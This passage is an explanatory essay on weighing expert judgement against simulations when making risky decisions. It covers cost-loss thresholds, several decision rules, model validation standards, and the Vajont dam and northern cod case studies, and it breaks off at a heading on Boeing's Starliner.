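Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the cost-loss rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to help, the cost of responding, C, is $60. If a wolf kills three sheep worth $200 each, the loss, L, is $600. C is 10% of L, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to nine in ten of his alarms may then be false.

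Now take the owner of a dam. Emptying the reservoir for the season would cost $1 million in lost electricity, and a failure would cost $1 billion, so the threshold is 0.1%. The engineer who has run the dam for decades puts the chance of failure this season at 0.01%. A new simulation of water seeping through the rock gives 2%. The owner thinks the simulation is probably wrong and gives it a weight of only 10%:

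0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 0.01% = 0.209%

This is twice the threshold, so she should empty the reservoir. Any weight above 4.5% would have been enough.

If we swap the figures, so that the engineer estimates a 2% chance of failure and the simulation gives 0.01%, the owner should leave the reservoir full only if she gives the simulation a weight of more than 95.5%. The table shows how the required weight changes with the cost of the precaution.

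| Cost of emptying the reservoir | Threshold | Weight needed to act on a 2% warning | Weight needed to rely on a 0.01% reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 0.05% | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| $1 million | 0.1% | 4.5% | 95.5% |
| $5 million | 0.5% | 24.6% | 75.4% |
| $10 million | 1.0% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| $15 million | 1.5% | 74.9% | 25.1% |

A warning needs less trust than a reassurance here only because the precaution is cheap compared with the loss. If the precaution cost $15 million, the reassurance would need less trust. A cheap precaution is a reason to heed a warning from either the engineer or the simulation, even when the other indicates no problem.

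### The value of another test

The owner may be able to find out more before she chooses. Suppose the simulation gives 2% because it assumes a weak seam in the rock, and her 10% is the chance that the seam exists. If she empties the reservoir now, she pays $1 million. If drilling could settle the question, there would be a 10% chance that she found the seam and paid the $1 million anyway. There would be a 90% chance that she found solid rock and kept the reservoir full, at an expected loss of $100,000. On average that comes to

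0.10 × $1,000,000 + 0.90 × $100,000 = $190,000

So she should be willing to pay up to $810,000 for the drilling.

A less reliable test is worth less. If the drill had only an 80% chance of finding an existing seam, the test's value would drop to $430,000. If it had only a 50% chance, a clean result would still leave a 0.115% chance of failure. The owner would then empty the reservoir whatever the drill found, so the test would be worth nothing to her.

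Waiting for a result also increases the expected loss. If the season lasts six months, each week of drilling with the reservoir full adds about $80,000. The 2011 tsunami hit the Fukushima nuclear plant after its operator had asked for further study of a tsunami warning.

### Where the arithmetic can mislead

The owner made up the 10%, since a one-off decision like hers comes with no record of past errors. The calculation is still useful because she only needs to judge whether the weight is above 4.5%, and she could defend that judgement to an inspector much more easily than an exact figure. If she can't tell whether it is above 4.5%, the test is worth considering.

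Shared bias is harder to deal with, because the weighting formula assumes that neither source consistently errs in one direction. Suppose silt has built up in the harbour since the last survey, and both the model and the captain now predict levels that are 30 centimetres too low. Any weighted average of the two will be too low by the same amount. Their agreement would reassure the mayor, even though it is weak evidence that they are right. The only remedy is independent evidence, such as a new survey or a gauge.

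Low thresholds also seem to let anyone with a frightening model dictate what everyone else does, because even a tiny probability exceeds C/L if the claimed loss is big enough. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, replies that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. That may answer the objection, but it doesn't settle how much weight those claims deserve. Ord and colleagues reply to a more extreme version, in which dropping a pencil might destroy the world. They say that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel.

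C, the cost of taking a precaution, should include all the harm done by false alarms. Emptying a reservoir may leave farmers without water, and moving frail patients out of a hospital can kill some of them. People also stop obeying warnings that keep proving false. In Roulston and Smith's simplest model, the share of people who comply equals the probability threshold at which forecasters issue a warning. The best threshold is then about 58% for any very low C/L. The UK Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather. But when confident forecasts are rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms, the gain from raising the threshold is small, under 5% in some of their calculations.

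The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on which losses the decision-maker most wants to avoid. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) considered a hazard that strikes on one day in 30 and a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss. Average losses were lowest when forecasters issued false warnings on about 8% of harmless days. To limit losses in the worst months, they had to accept false warnings on about 23% of harmless days. Stephenson also found that for extremely rare events, warnings reduce the average loss only if forecasters issue them much less often than the events happen.

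Some alarming models can also be tested on less dramatic cases. If the seepage simulation gave a 2% chance of failure per season for each of 100 similar dams, about 20 of them should have failed in ten seasons. If none did, the owner could reasonably give the simulation almost no weight.

### Deciding without a single probability

Some decision theorists think this much uncertainty shouldn't be reduced to one number. The oldest alternative, maximin, ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For the dam owner, the worst outcome is a $1 million bill if she empties the reservoir and a $1 billion disaster if she doesn't. Under maximin, she would empty it at any cost below $1 billion, as if the dam were certain to fail otherwise.

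Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is less extreme. Regret is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost in hindsight. If the owner empties the reservoir needlessly, her regret is C. If she leaves it full and the dam fails, her regret is L − C. The rule minimizes the larger of these two regrets, so she empties the reservoir whenever C is less than half of L, as if the dam had a 50% chance of failing. Both rules are easy to apply when nobody can estimate a probability, but they ignore both the engineer's decades of experience and the simulation.

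A third rule, maximin expected utility, keeps probabilities but allows several estimates at once. The owner calculates the expected cost of each option under every estimate she takes seriously, then judges each option by the highest of those costs. If she admits both the engineer's 0.01% and the simulation's 2%, the simulation's estimate determines her choice, as if she had given it all the weight. If she excludes the simulation, the engineer's estimate determines it. *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* (Bradley, 2024) surveys this and related rules and finds that none of them settles how many models to include. A small set gives precise advice that may be wrong, while a large one gives advice so cautious that an insurer who followed it might sell no policies.

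Robert Lempert of RAND is the best-known advocate of robust decision-making, which starts from the available choices. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), he describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts model a proposed plan under thousands of combinations of assumptions to find out when it fails. Then they look for a plan that does acceptably well in nearly all of them. For the dam, they might find that a full reservoir is dangerous only if the seam exists and the spring floods are high. The owner could then lower the water by a third, put pressure gauges in the rock and empty the reservoir only if the readings rise. The engineer and the modeller might both accept this plan without agreeing on a probability. But someone still has to choose which assumptions to vary, and if no compromise plan exists, the owner still faces the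 original dispute.

The confidence approach tries to answer Bradley's question about how many models to admit. Its maxim, from *Confidence and decision* (Hill 2013), is that the higher the stakes of a decision, the more confidence we need in a probability judgement before using it. People can be more confident in a wide range than in a narrow one, so higher stakes call for a wider range. Climate scientists already attach confidence levels to such judgements. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill 2025) cites the official estimates of how far the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Scientists have high confidence that the figure is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C.

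*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) applies the idea to hurricane insurance. One leading firm combines 13 models of how often hurricanes reach the US coast, and some of them contradict each other. Some assume that the Atlantic switches between active and quiet periods, while others treat the last quiet period as an effect of volcanic particles and don't predict its return. The firm averages the models, giving more weight to those that better reproduce the past. But the record contains only about 300 storms, a third of them major, and different ways of scoring the models can give very different weights.

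In one worked example, an insurer has to price a policy that pays $100,000 if a hurricane hits Fort Lauderdale within the year. Ten models put the chance of a hit between 0.61% and 0.92%, with a weighted average of 0.72%. The insurer must also hold $100,000 in reserve, which costs $5,000 a year. The average gives a lowest sensible price of $5,000 + $720 = $5,720. Some real insurers distrust the average and inflate it by a factor that managers choose more or less arbitrarily. Doubling the average would raise the lowest price to $6,440.

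With the confidence approach, the insurer first ranks the models and sorts the resulting ranges into low, medium and high confidence. It then decides that its stakes require medium confidence, which here means the range covered by the best five models, 0.68% to 0.76%. It uses the least favourable figure in that range and charges at least $5,760. If the stakes had required high confidence, it would have used 0.91% and charged $5,910. The extra caution is modest and has a stated reason, unlike the doubling. But people chose the boundaries between the levels, and Roussos and colleagues move one boundary during the example because the modellers distrust a model designed for another region.

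*Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill 2019) defends the approach as a replacement for the standard theory when uncertainty is severe. A defender of the standard theory could reply that a model's weight should already reflect doubts about it, and that adjusting for those doubts again according to the stakes makes people pay too much for safety. In the expected-cost calculation, only the ratio C/L matters, so a village with C = $60 and L = $600 should act at the same probability as a country with C = $6 billion and L = $60 billion. Under Hill's maxim, the country should first consider a wider range of estimates than the village.

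For the dam, the choice of rule matters more than any plausible adjustment to the weights. The table shows the highest price at which the owner should empty the reservoir under each rule.

| Rule | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|
| Expected cost, engineer's estimate only | $0.1 million |
| Expected cost, 10% weight on the simulation | $2.1 million |
| Maximin expected utility, both estimates admitted | $20 million |
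| Minimax regret | $500 million |
| Maximin | $1 billion |

The confidence approach gives $0.1 million if the owner is content with the engineer's estimate alone, and $20 million if the stakes lead her to include the simulation's as well. At the actual price of $1 million, she would leave the reservoir full only if she ignored the simulation almost completely. At $10 million the rules give different answers, and she would have to decide whether to give the simulation nearly half the weight, or whether a failure would be so terrible that she should act on the simulation's figure even if she trusts it less than that. To judge the weight, she needs to know how well the simulation has been checked against real rock and water.

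## How is a simulation shown to be good enough for a decision?

Every simulation leaves something out, but the dam owner can find out whether hers is accurate enough for the decision she faces. Philosophers of science call this adequacy for purpose, and a model may be adequate for one purpose but not another.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) designed a simple blood pump and invited engineers to simulate it without seeing any measurements. In *Results of the Interlaboratory Computational Fluid Dynamics Study*, Ponnaluri, Hariharan and colleagues (2022) compared the 24 entries with laboratory tests at up to six combinations of flow and pump speed. No entrant predicted everything accurately under all conditions. Of the eight that predicted damage to red blood cells, only one got the amount right under most conditions, but most correctly predicted how the damage would change between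 conditions. Their models could not have shown that the pump was safe, but an engineer could have used them to find the most harmful settings and then tested real blood at those settings.

### The steps of validation

The modeller starts with verification, usually by running the program on a problem that has an exact answer. *Establishing the Credibility of Computational Models of Blood Pumps* (Goodin and Taskin, 2026) describes a team that simulated blood flow through a heart with an implanted pump. The team first tested its program on two textbook flows through a tube and found errors below 2.4%. Such programs divide space into small cells, so the modeller also reruns the simulation with smaller cells to see whether the answer changes.

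Next, the modeller works out how much the uncertain inputs affect the results. They give each input a range, run the simulation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges, and report the spread of results. In the heart study, the results depended most on the heart rate, the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, and the characteristics of the pump, so those were the inputs most worth measuring well. The spread reflects only errors in the inputs, not errors in the equations, which are the same in every run.

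Then the modeller compares the model with data that she didn't use for tuning. Take a new dam whose reservoir is still filling. The modeller assumes that water seeps through the rock in proportion to its depth:

seepage = k × depth

Here k measures how easily the rock lets water through. She doesn't know that the pressure also opens small cracks. With these cracks, the true seepage in litres per second is 0.5 × depth + 0.01 × depth². She takes 100 readings at each of three depths, 10, 20 and 30 metres, where the true seepage is 6, 14 and 24 litres per second. Each reading is typically off by 1 litre per second.

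She tunes k to fit the readings as closely as possible and gets 0.757. Because she has 300 readings, the usual statistical formula gives a margin of error of only 0.005. For a depth of 40 metres, her model predicts about 30 litres per second. When the water reaches that depth, the gauges show 36.

Whether that miss matters depends on the decision. She can ignore the miss if the dam's drains can carry 200 litres per second, but not if they can carry only 35. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* likewise argues that, for devices that carry blood, the acceptable gap between simulation and experiment should depend on the harm a wrong decision could do and on how close the prediction is to the level at which blood cells break.

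Many decisions have to be made before a test like this is possible. Thompson and Smith distinguish "weather-like" tasks, in which modellers can repeatedly compare forecasts with outcomes, from "climate-like" tasks, in which the outcome arrives too late to help. In climate-like tasks, modellers can still check how well a model reproduces the past. A bad fit can show that the model is inadequate, but a good fit is only weak evidence that it is adequate, because the modellers may have tuned it to match that past. Someone then has to judge how far to trust the model, as the climate scientists did with their models' temperature range for 2100.

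### What tuning can hide

The dam modeller's mistake was to treat every mismatch as measurement error. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan's *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001) gave statisticians a standard way to avoid this. In its simplest form, it is

observation = model output + discrepancy + measurement error

The discrepancy, or structural error, is the gap under given conditions between the real system and the model with its best parameter values. By leaving this term out, the modeller assumed it was zero. The tuning then raised k from its true value of 0.5 to 0.757 to make up for the cracks missing from the model. At the full depth of 60 metres, she would predict 45 litres per second, with a margin of 0.3, when the true value is 66. More readings would narrow the margin without correcting the prediction.

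Adding the discrepancy term makes her less confident, but it doesn't give her the right value of k. The true seepage at the three depths is matched exactly by a k of 0.5 with discrepancies of 1, 4 and 9 litres per second, and also by a k of 0.8 with discrepancies of −2, −2 and 0. She can't tell from the readings which is right, but an engineer who knows the rock may be able to help. If he is sure that whatever the model leaves out can only add to the flow, the discrepancy can't be negative. Then k can't be above 0.6, because a higher value would give more than the 6 litres per second at 10 metres. That rules out her estimate of 0.757, despite its tiny margin of error.

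In *Learning about Physical Parameters* (2014), Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan used a simulation that left out friction to study a simple machine whose efficiency falls as it works harder. They recovered the machine's true efficiency only when they put realistic knowledge about the missing friction into the discrepancy term, which represents the difference between the simulation and reality. So an expert who distrusts a simulation can sometimes improve it by saying in which direction it is likely to be wrong.

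The last step is to state the validated range, the conditions under which somebody has compared the model with reality. For the new dam, this is now 10 to 40 metres. Engineers who know the discrepancy at 40 metres still don't know what it will be at 60, where new cracks may open. Scale can also limit the range. Val Snow, who models how farmland loses nutrients, writes in a discussion of her essay *Should I trust that model?* that researchers usually test such models on patches of about 1 to 100 square metres. Farmers and officials need answers for 1 to 100 hectares, an area 10,000 times larger, and nobody can collect data at that scale.

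### Matching the evidence to the decision

In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for deciding how much checking a medical-device simulation needs. According to *Computational modeling and simulation* (Mezher, 2022), the FDA based its draft guidance heavily on that standard. The FDA published the final version, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, in November 2023.

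Under V&V 40, the modeller writes down the question and the "context of use", which is the model's role in answering it alongside other evidence. She then grades model influence (how much the decision depends on the model rather than on other evidence) and decision consequence (how much harm a wrong decision could do). Goodin and Taskin combine these grades into a risk score from 1 to 5. The higher the score, the more rigorous the checks should be.

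| Decision consequence | Low influence | Medium influence | High influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 3 |

One example of the method uses the FDA's pump and some invented results. A manufacturer first wants to use the pump during heart surgery. Its engineers run the simulation to find the two settings likely to damage blood most, then test real blood at those settings. Later the manufacturer wants to implant the pump in patients with failing hearts. The engineers now have blood tests at three settings, but at two further extremes the simulation is the only evidence that the pump is safe, so the model's influence on the decision is high. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high, because a patient whose implanted pump destroys blood cells may need another operation. Together, these give a risk score of 5.

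The engineers verify the code, repeat the laboratory tests five times at each setting and calculate how uncertainty in the inputs affects the predictions. They express the damage relative to a pump already on the market, so any value up to 1 is acceptable. At the first tested setting, the damage is acceptable after allowing for uncertainty. At the other two tested settings, it may exceed 1. The engineers accept one of the untested settings on the assumption that the simulation's error there is similar to its error at the first tested setting. They can't accept the other untested setting, so the manufacturer needs more evidence, such as animal tests. Even the untested setting they accept is doubtful, because Ponnaluri and colleagues found that accuracy for this pump varied from one setting to another.

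The simulation of the heart with an implanted pump scored only 3. A wrong answer could have contributed to a death, but the model had little influence because animal tests and clinical trials would follow. A model that overrules an expert belongs in the table's right-hand column, because the decision would have been different without it. Models also often have high influence where nobody has relevant experience, which is where the evidence the standard calls for is hardest to get.

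NASA's standard is mainly about what the decision-maker gets to hear. The agency developed it after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, before which engineers had used a damage model called Crater far outside its validated range. The current version is 7009B, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), and NASA (2026) has drafted a new handbook to go with it. Analysts who follow the standard must give the decision-maker:

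- their best estimate, with its uncertainty or a plain statement that they have no estimate of the uncertainty;
- ratings of the evidence behind the model and its results, usually from 0 to 4;
- warnings about any broken assumptions, exceeded limits or unresolved defects;
- the findings of technical reviews and the qualifications of the people who built and ran the model;
- the risks of accepting the result.

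If analysts use a model outside its validated range, they must label the result with the limit they exceeded, by how much, and the likely effect. On NASA's validation scale, a model gets 2 if its key outputs match data from a sufficiently similar system, and 4 only if all its outputs match the real system across its full range of operation. NASA sets no minimum, so a manager may still act on a model rated 0, but she will know its rating. NASA recommends reporting dissenting technical opinions but does not require it, so an engineer's objection to the simulation may never reach the manager through the official report, even if the analysts meet every requirement.

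### Can anyone prove a model right?

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of proving it true rather than checking its code. Proof is possible in a closed system such as arithmetic, but natural systems are open. A groundwater model, for example, depends on rock that nobody has sampled and on future rain and pumping. If its forecast fails, the modeller can't be sure which assumption was wrong. Successful forecasts can support the model but can't prove it, because two errors may have cancelled out or a quite different model might have done as well.

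A simulation's errors sometimes cancel out in practice. Ponnaluri and colleagues found that an entrant's model could predict blood damage in a pump accurately even when its predictions of the flow that causes the damage were fairly inaccurate. Such a model might fail if an engineer changed the pump's shape.

*Predictive Accuracy of a Ground-Water Model* (Leonard Konikow, 1986) describes how a well-tuned model of an open system can fail. An earlier modeller had tuned a model of two river basins in Arizona to about 40 years of records and used it to forecast water levels for 1965 to 1974. Konikow checked the forecast at 77 wells and found that it overestimated the fall in water level by 73 feet on average, mainly because people pumped much less water than the modeller had assumed. The errors also varied from well to well in ways that pumping didn't explain, so the model's structure was probably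 wrong too.

Oreskes and her colleagues are right that a model of an open system can't be proved correct, but a decision-maker seldom needs proof. The atmosphere is an open system, yet hurricane forecasters know from past storms roughly how large each model's errors are. An engineer's experience of an open system can't prove his view either. The argument counts most against a modeller who calls a model "validated" without saying for what use or how large its errors were.

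### Small errors in the equations

In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014), Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley, Hailiang Du and Leonard Smith argue that even a tiny structural error can ruin a forecast. They imagine a pond in which p is the number of fish as a share of the maximum. According to the model, next year's share will be

m = 4p(1 − p)

In the real pond it will be m − 0.02m(1 − m). The two rules never differ by more than half a percentage point in a single year. The table shows the results of both, starting from a population at 20% of the maximum.

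| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 64% | 92% | 29% | 82% | 59% | 97% | 11% | 40% |
| Real pond | 64% | 93% | 27% | 79% | 66% | 90% | 37% | 93% |

The forecast is useless by year seven, even though the modeller knew the starting population exactly. When starting conditions are uncertain, weather forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starts and treat the spread of results as probabilities. That method doesn't help here, because every run uses the wrong rule. A bookmaker who set odds from the model's probabilities would lose money to anyone who knew the correct rule.

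Thompson and Smith call this the Hawkmoth Effect, after the better-known Butterfly Effect, in which a small error in the starting conditions grows. It is one reason they warn about "model-land", an imaginary world in which simulations are perfect. If a dam survives in 980 of 1,000 runs, the 2% failure rate describes the simulated dam. Applying that rate to the real dam requires an argument that the model's equations are close enough to reality. Modellers make this easy to forget when they use the same word for a simulated temperature and a real one.

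Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin reply in *The Adventures of Climate Science in the Sweet Land of Idle Arguments* (2016) that the pond is only an analogy, and that many climate forecasts differ from it in important ways. Climate scientists mostly predict averages over decades, not the state of the atmosphere on a given day. In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2019), Lukas Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and Winsberg add that the mathematics doesn't show that such rapid divergence is common.

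In the pond example, the model's long-run average population is 50% of the maximum, and the real average is only about a quarter of a percentage point lower. The model therefore predicts the long-run average very well, even though it is useless for predicting the eighth year. This won't be true of every system, since an error in the equations can shift an average too. Frigg, Smith and David Stainforth aimed one of their main criticisms at detailed local climate projections for Britain, where officials wanted much more than a global average. A decision-maker who needs a precise local forecast should worry more about the Hawkmoth Effect than one who needs a broad trend.

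### More detail and more models

In *Seven Problems with Massive Simulation Models for Policy Decision-Making*, Grüne-Yanoff warns that adding missing detail to reduce structural error can make a model less useful. He compares simulations of a smallpox attack. In a simple one by Kaplan and colleagues, where 10 million people mix evenly, vaccinating everyone led to 560 deaths, while tracing and vaccinating the contacts of the sick led to 110,000. Burke and colleagues then simulated artificial towns of up to about 50,000 people with homes, schools and workplaces. Eubank and colleagues simulated Portland, Oregon, with 1.5 million people moving between some 181,000 places. Both teams concluded that tracing could contain an outbreak.

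The Portland model draws on census and transport data, which makes it look the most trustworthy, but the data didn't show how close people came to one another inside a building, so the modellers used what they called "reasonable guesses". They also assumed a tracing capacity that they admitted was probably unrealistic. The comparison between policies depended heavily on whether sick people stayed at home. The modellers had no data on that either, so they tried three possibilities, which they could have done with a much smaller model.

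Grüne-Yanoff adds that a model with many adjustable parameters can fit random noise in its data. When dozens of parts interact, it is also hard to tell which produced the result. An official may trust such a model just because she recognises the streets. But Grüne-Yanoff didn't measure which smallpox model was more accurate, and the simple ones contain guesses too. He argues only against preferring detail by default. An official can't use a model of an imaginary town to predict which Portland hospital will fill first, but she may learn more from it than from a model of Portland when writing a national vaccination policy.

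Another response is to check whether several models agree. Suppose five teams simulate the seepage through a dam. Each has a 20% chance of making its own mistake, and all five assume that the rock has no cracks, which has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all five made separate mistakes is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, so agreement is good evidence against individual mistakes. But it doesn't reduce the 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong. Adding more models that assume uncracked rock therefore can't resolve an engineer's objection that the rock may be cracked, though simulating the cracks might.

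Models often share assumptions. Reto Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman drew a family tree of climate models in *Climate Model Genealogy* (2013) and found that many had inherited ideas and code from the same earlier models. Thompson and Smith doubt that the spread of results from several models is a probability distribution, because there are endless possible models and nobody sampled them at random. Disagreement is easier to interpret. If competent teams give answers between 20 and 70 litres per second, at least some of them are far wrong, and the decision-maker shouldn't trust a much narrower range from any one of them.

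### Questions to put to a modeller

Snow admits that by the time she is ready to explain why she trusts a model, her reasons have become largely tacit. A modeller can therefore be as hard to question as an experienced doctor. The questions below may help, and a decision-maker can ask the expert most of them too.

| Question | Answer that should lower the model's weight |
|---|---|
| What decision did you build this for? | A different one, or none in particular |
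| How often have you predicted a result before you knew it, and how far off were you? | Never, or only on data used for tuning |
| Is our case inside the validated range? | No, and nobody has estimated how the error grows outside it |
| Which input changes the advice most, and where did its value come from? | A guess, with no other values tried |
| What does the expert think you left out, and have you tried adding it? | Nobody has asked the expert |
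| When did the model last surprise you? | Recently, and nobody could explain why |
| With a hundred times the budget, would you refine these figures or build a different model? | Build a different model |
| What could we observe before the deadline that would show the model is wrong? | Nothing |

The question about the budget comes from Thompson and Smith. A modeller who would rather start again worries more about the model's structure than its numbers, so a narrow margin of error on those numbers means little.

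A simulation with only modest evidence behind it may still be good enough for some decisions. A few successful tests at lower water levels might justify the 4.5% weight that the dam owner needed to give the simulation to act on a warning, but they would fall far short of justifying the 95.5% she needed to rely on a reassurance.

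## What happens when a simulation says a course is safe?

The dam owner needed far more trust in the simulation to rely on a reassurance than to act on a warning, because emptying the reservoir would cost little compared with losing the dam. Real decision-makers have judged four such reassurances, about a reservoir in the Italian Alps, the cod off Newfoundland and two American spacecraft. They accepted three, and two of those three cases ended in disaster.

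### The Vajont dam

The Vajont dam, finished in September 1959, was then the tallest double-arched concrete dam in the world. Its owner, the electricity company SADE, began filling the reservoir in February 1960, and the slope of Monte Toc above the water soon started to move. That June, the geologist Edoardo Semenza and his colleague Giudici suggested that the slope was a huge ancient landslide. In October, an M-shaped crack about two kilometres long opened across it. In November, at least 700,000 cubic metres of the slope fell into the reservoir.

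The chronology in *The Vajont Landslide* (Genevois and Tecca, 2013) shows that the experts disagreed about what this meant. Leopold Müller, a rock mechanics specialist who advised SADE, concluded in February 1961 that about 200 million cubic metres were moving and that nobody could stabilise them. Giorgio Dal Piaz, the project's geologist since the 1920s, expected only small, slow movements. Professor Penta, who sat on the board that inspected the works, visited in April 1961 and saw no sign of a deep landslide and no immediate danger.

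SADE asked instead how high the water could stand without the wave doing serious harm if part of the slope fell. It gave the job to Augusto Ghetti, a professor of hydraulics at Padua, who built a 1:200 scale model of the reservoir. In 1961 and 1962 he tipped gravel into the water at different speeds and from different parts of the slope. In the worst test with the water at 700 metres above sea level, the wave reached 27 metres at the dam and went over the top by 2 metres. Ghetti concluded that 700 metres was a level of "absolute safety".

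The table compares that series of tests with the slide that came on 9 October 1963.

| | Tests, with the water at 700 m | The real slide |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Loose, rounded gravel | Layers of limestone that largely held together |
| Volume | Two slides, planned at 20–40 million m³ each | About 275 million m³ |
| Sequence | Eastern and western parts separately | Both at once |
| Duration | At least a minute for each part | Probably about half a minute |
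| Highest wave on the shore | 31 m | More than 200 m |
| Water over the dam | About 21,000 m³ | At least 25 million m³ |

Ghetti used gravel because it was technically difficult to run the tests with a material that flowed as the rock mass might. Müller, who gave the gravest warning, also expected the slope to come down in separate parts at different times, which was one of the model's main assumptions. The volume Ghetti modelled is harder to excuse. SADE had commissioned the tests three days before Müller reported his estimate of 200 million cubic metres, but they continued for over a year afterwards.

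In *3D Simulation of Vajont Disaster. Part 2*, Franci, Cremonesi and colleagues later tested these assumptions separately in a computer simulation. When they let only the western part fall, but gave it the properties of real rock, the wave still rose as much as 45 metres above the dam. When they replaced the rock with gravel, the slide never moved faster than 3 metres a second and no water crossed the dam. The gravel therefore distorted Ghetti's results more than the separate releases did. His model seems to have been a fair guide to what would happen if a slow mass of gravel slid into the reservoir. Franci and colleagues, however, already knew how the real slide had gone when they chose their rock's properties.

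The model made Müller's warning look harmless without contradicting him about whether the mountain would fall. It implied that SADE could tolerate a landslide as long as it kept the water low enough. In July 1962 the 700-metre level became the official precaution, and by November the water had reached it. The slope sped up, SADE lowered the water, and the movement slowed almost to nothing. In March 1963 SADE asked to go up to 715 metres, and by September the water stood at 710, above the level the tests had supported.

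The slope sped up again, and at the end of September SADE began to draw the water down. On the morning of 9 October the engineer in charge of the site wrote that he wanted to reach 695 metres to have a safety margin in case of waves. That level gave a safety margin only if the scale model was right. At 10.39 that evening, with the water at about 700 metres, the slope fell. The wave went over the dam, which survived, and destroyed the town of Longarone and several villages, killing about 2,000 people.

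### Northern cod

Canada's calculations for northern cod contained the same error year after year, whereas the tests at Vajont were wrong once. The northern cod lives off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, and foreign trawlers had badly depleted it by 1977, when Canada took control of the sea out to 200 nautical miles. Each year after that, government scientists estimated how many cod there were and the fisheries minister set a quota. The policy was to take a little under a fifth of the fish that were big enough to catch.

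The scientists could not count cod directly, so they estimated the size of each year's brood by adding up how many of its fish the fleets had landed and allowing for natural deaths. This method is fairly accurate for a brood that is nearly all dead, but a quota depends on the fish still alive. To estimate those, the scientists tuned the model to a research ship's survey and to the amount commercial trawlers caught per hour of fishing.

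Catch rates are a poor guide to the size of a shrinking stock when the remaining fish gather together. Suppose a fishing ground has 100 squares with 10,000 cod in each, and a trawler catches 1% of the cod in a square every hour, or 100 fish. If half the cod disappear and the rest crowd into 50 squares, each of those squares still holds 10,000 fish. The trawlers find them with sonar and still catch 100 an hour, so their records show no decline, even though the stock has dropped from 1 million to 500,000. A fisher whose trap is in one of the empty squares catches nothing.

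Suppose the quota is a fifth of the estimated stock. Officials who relied on the trawlers would allow a catch of 200,000 fish, which is 40% of the remaining cod. A survey ship that sampled squares at random would find the true fall. If the scientists averaged the two estimates, they would get 750,000 cod and allow a catch of 150,000, which is still 30%. The next year there would be fewer cod, probably packed just as tightly, and the quota would again be a larger share of them.

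George Rose and David Kulka later found this pattern in the northern cod, where trawlers' catch rates rose as the stock declined (*Hyperaggregation of Fish and Fisheries: How Catch-per-Unit-Effort Increased as the Northern Cod Declined*, 1999). The survey was an independent but noisy check. In 1986 it gave an unusually high figure, which encouraged the scientists to believe the stock was still growing.

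Inshore fishers, who worked from small boats with traps and nets, had a different impression. Their landings had fallen from more than 110,000 tonnes in 1982 to about 70,000 in 1986, and they blamed the offshore trawlers. Their association hired biologists from Memorial University in Newfoundland, who argued in 1986 that the government had repeatedly overestimated the stock.

The fishers' evidence was ambiguous at the time, so officials had reason to doubt it. Inshore boats depend on cod following capelin, a small prey fish, towards the coast in summer, and a band of cold water can keep the cod away. A poor inshore season could therefore mean that there were fewer cod or that the cod had stayed offshore. Fishers had also set more and better gear, so even a steady catch could hide a decline in the stock. Inshore landings recovered after 1986 and were back above 100,000 tonnes by the end of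 the decade. The recovery seemed to support the scientists, even though the stock was heading for collapse.

The fishers also disagreed with one another. Trawler captains, who were experienced too, were reporting excellent catches. The two fleets were competing for the same quota, so each had an interest in its own account. An official who wanted to defer to experience would have had to choose which fishers to believe.

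The government asked outsiders to review the science. A task group led by the American fisheries scientist Dayton Alverson reported in 1987 that the fleets had been taking a larger share of the cod than intended, but it thought that cold water and other natural changes could explain much of the inshore decline. Early in 1989 the government's own scientists, with more survey data, sharply lowered their estimate of the stock. The model no longer supported the existing quota, and keeping to the official policy would have meant cutting it from 266,000 tonnes to 125,000. The government was worried about jobs, and the minister set it at 235,000.

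A second review, led by Leslie Harris, the president of Memorial University, found in 1990 that the scientists had been too confident in forecasts based on short and unreliable series of data. It recommended a further cut, though a much smaller one than the official policy implied. In July 1992, after surveys had shown the stock collapsing, the government closed the fishery for a planned two years, which put some 30,000 people out of work. It allowed limited inshore fishing in later years but did not formally end the moratorium until 2024.

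Scientists still argue about how much of the northern cod collapse was due to fishing and how much to unusually cold water. Whichever mattered more, using commercial catch rates to track a stock carries a serious risk of overestimating it, as Carl Walters and Jean-Jacques Maguire concluded in *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse* (1996). Inshore fishers could have helped most by pointing out where the cod had disappeared. This would have revealed a gap in the model's structure, which didn't account for that information, and it would have been valuable even if the fishers were wrong about the total stock.

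### Boeing's Starliner

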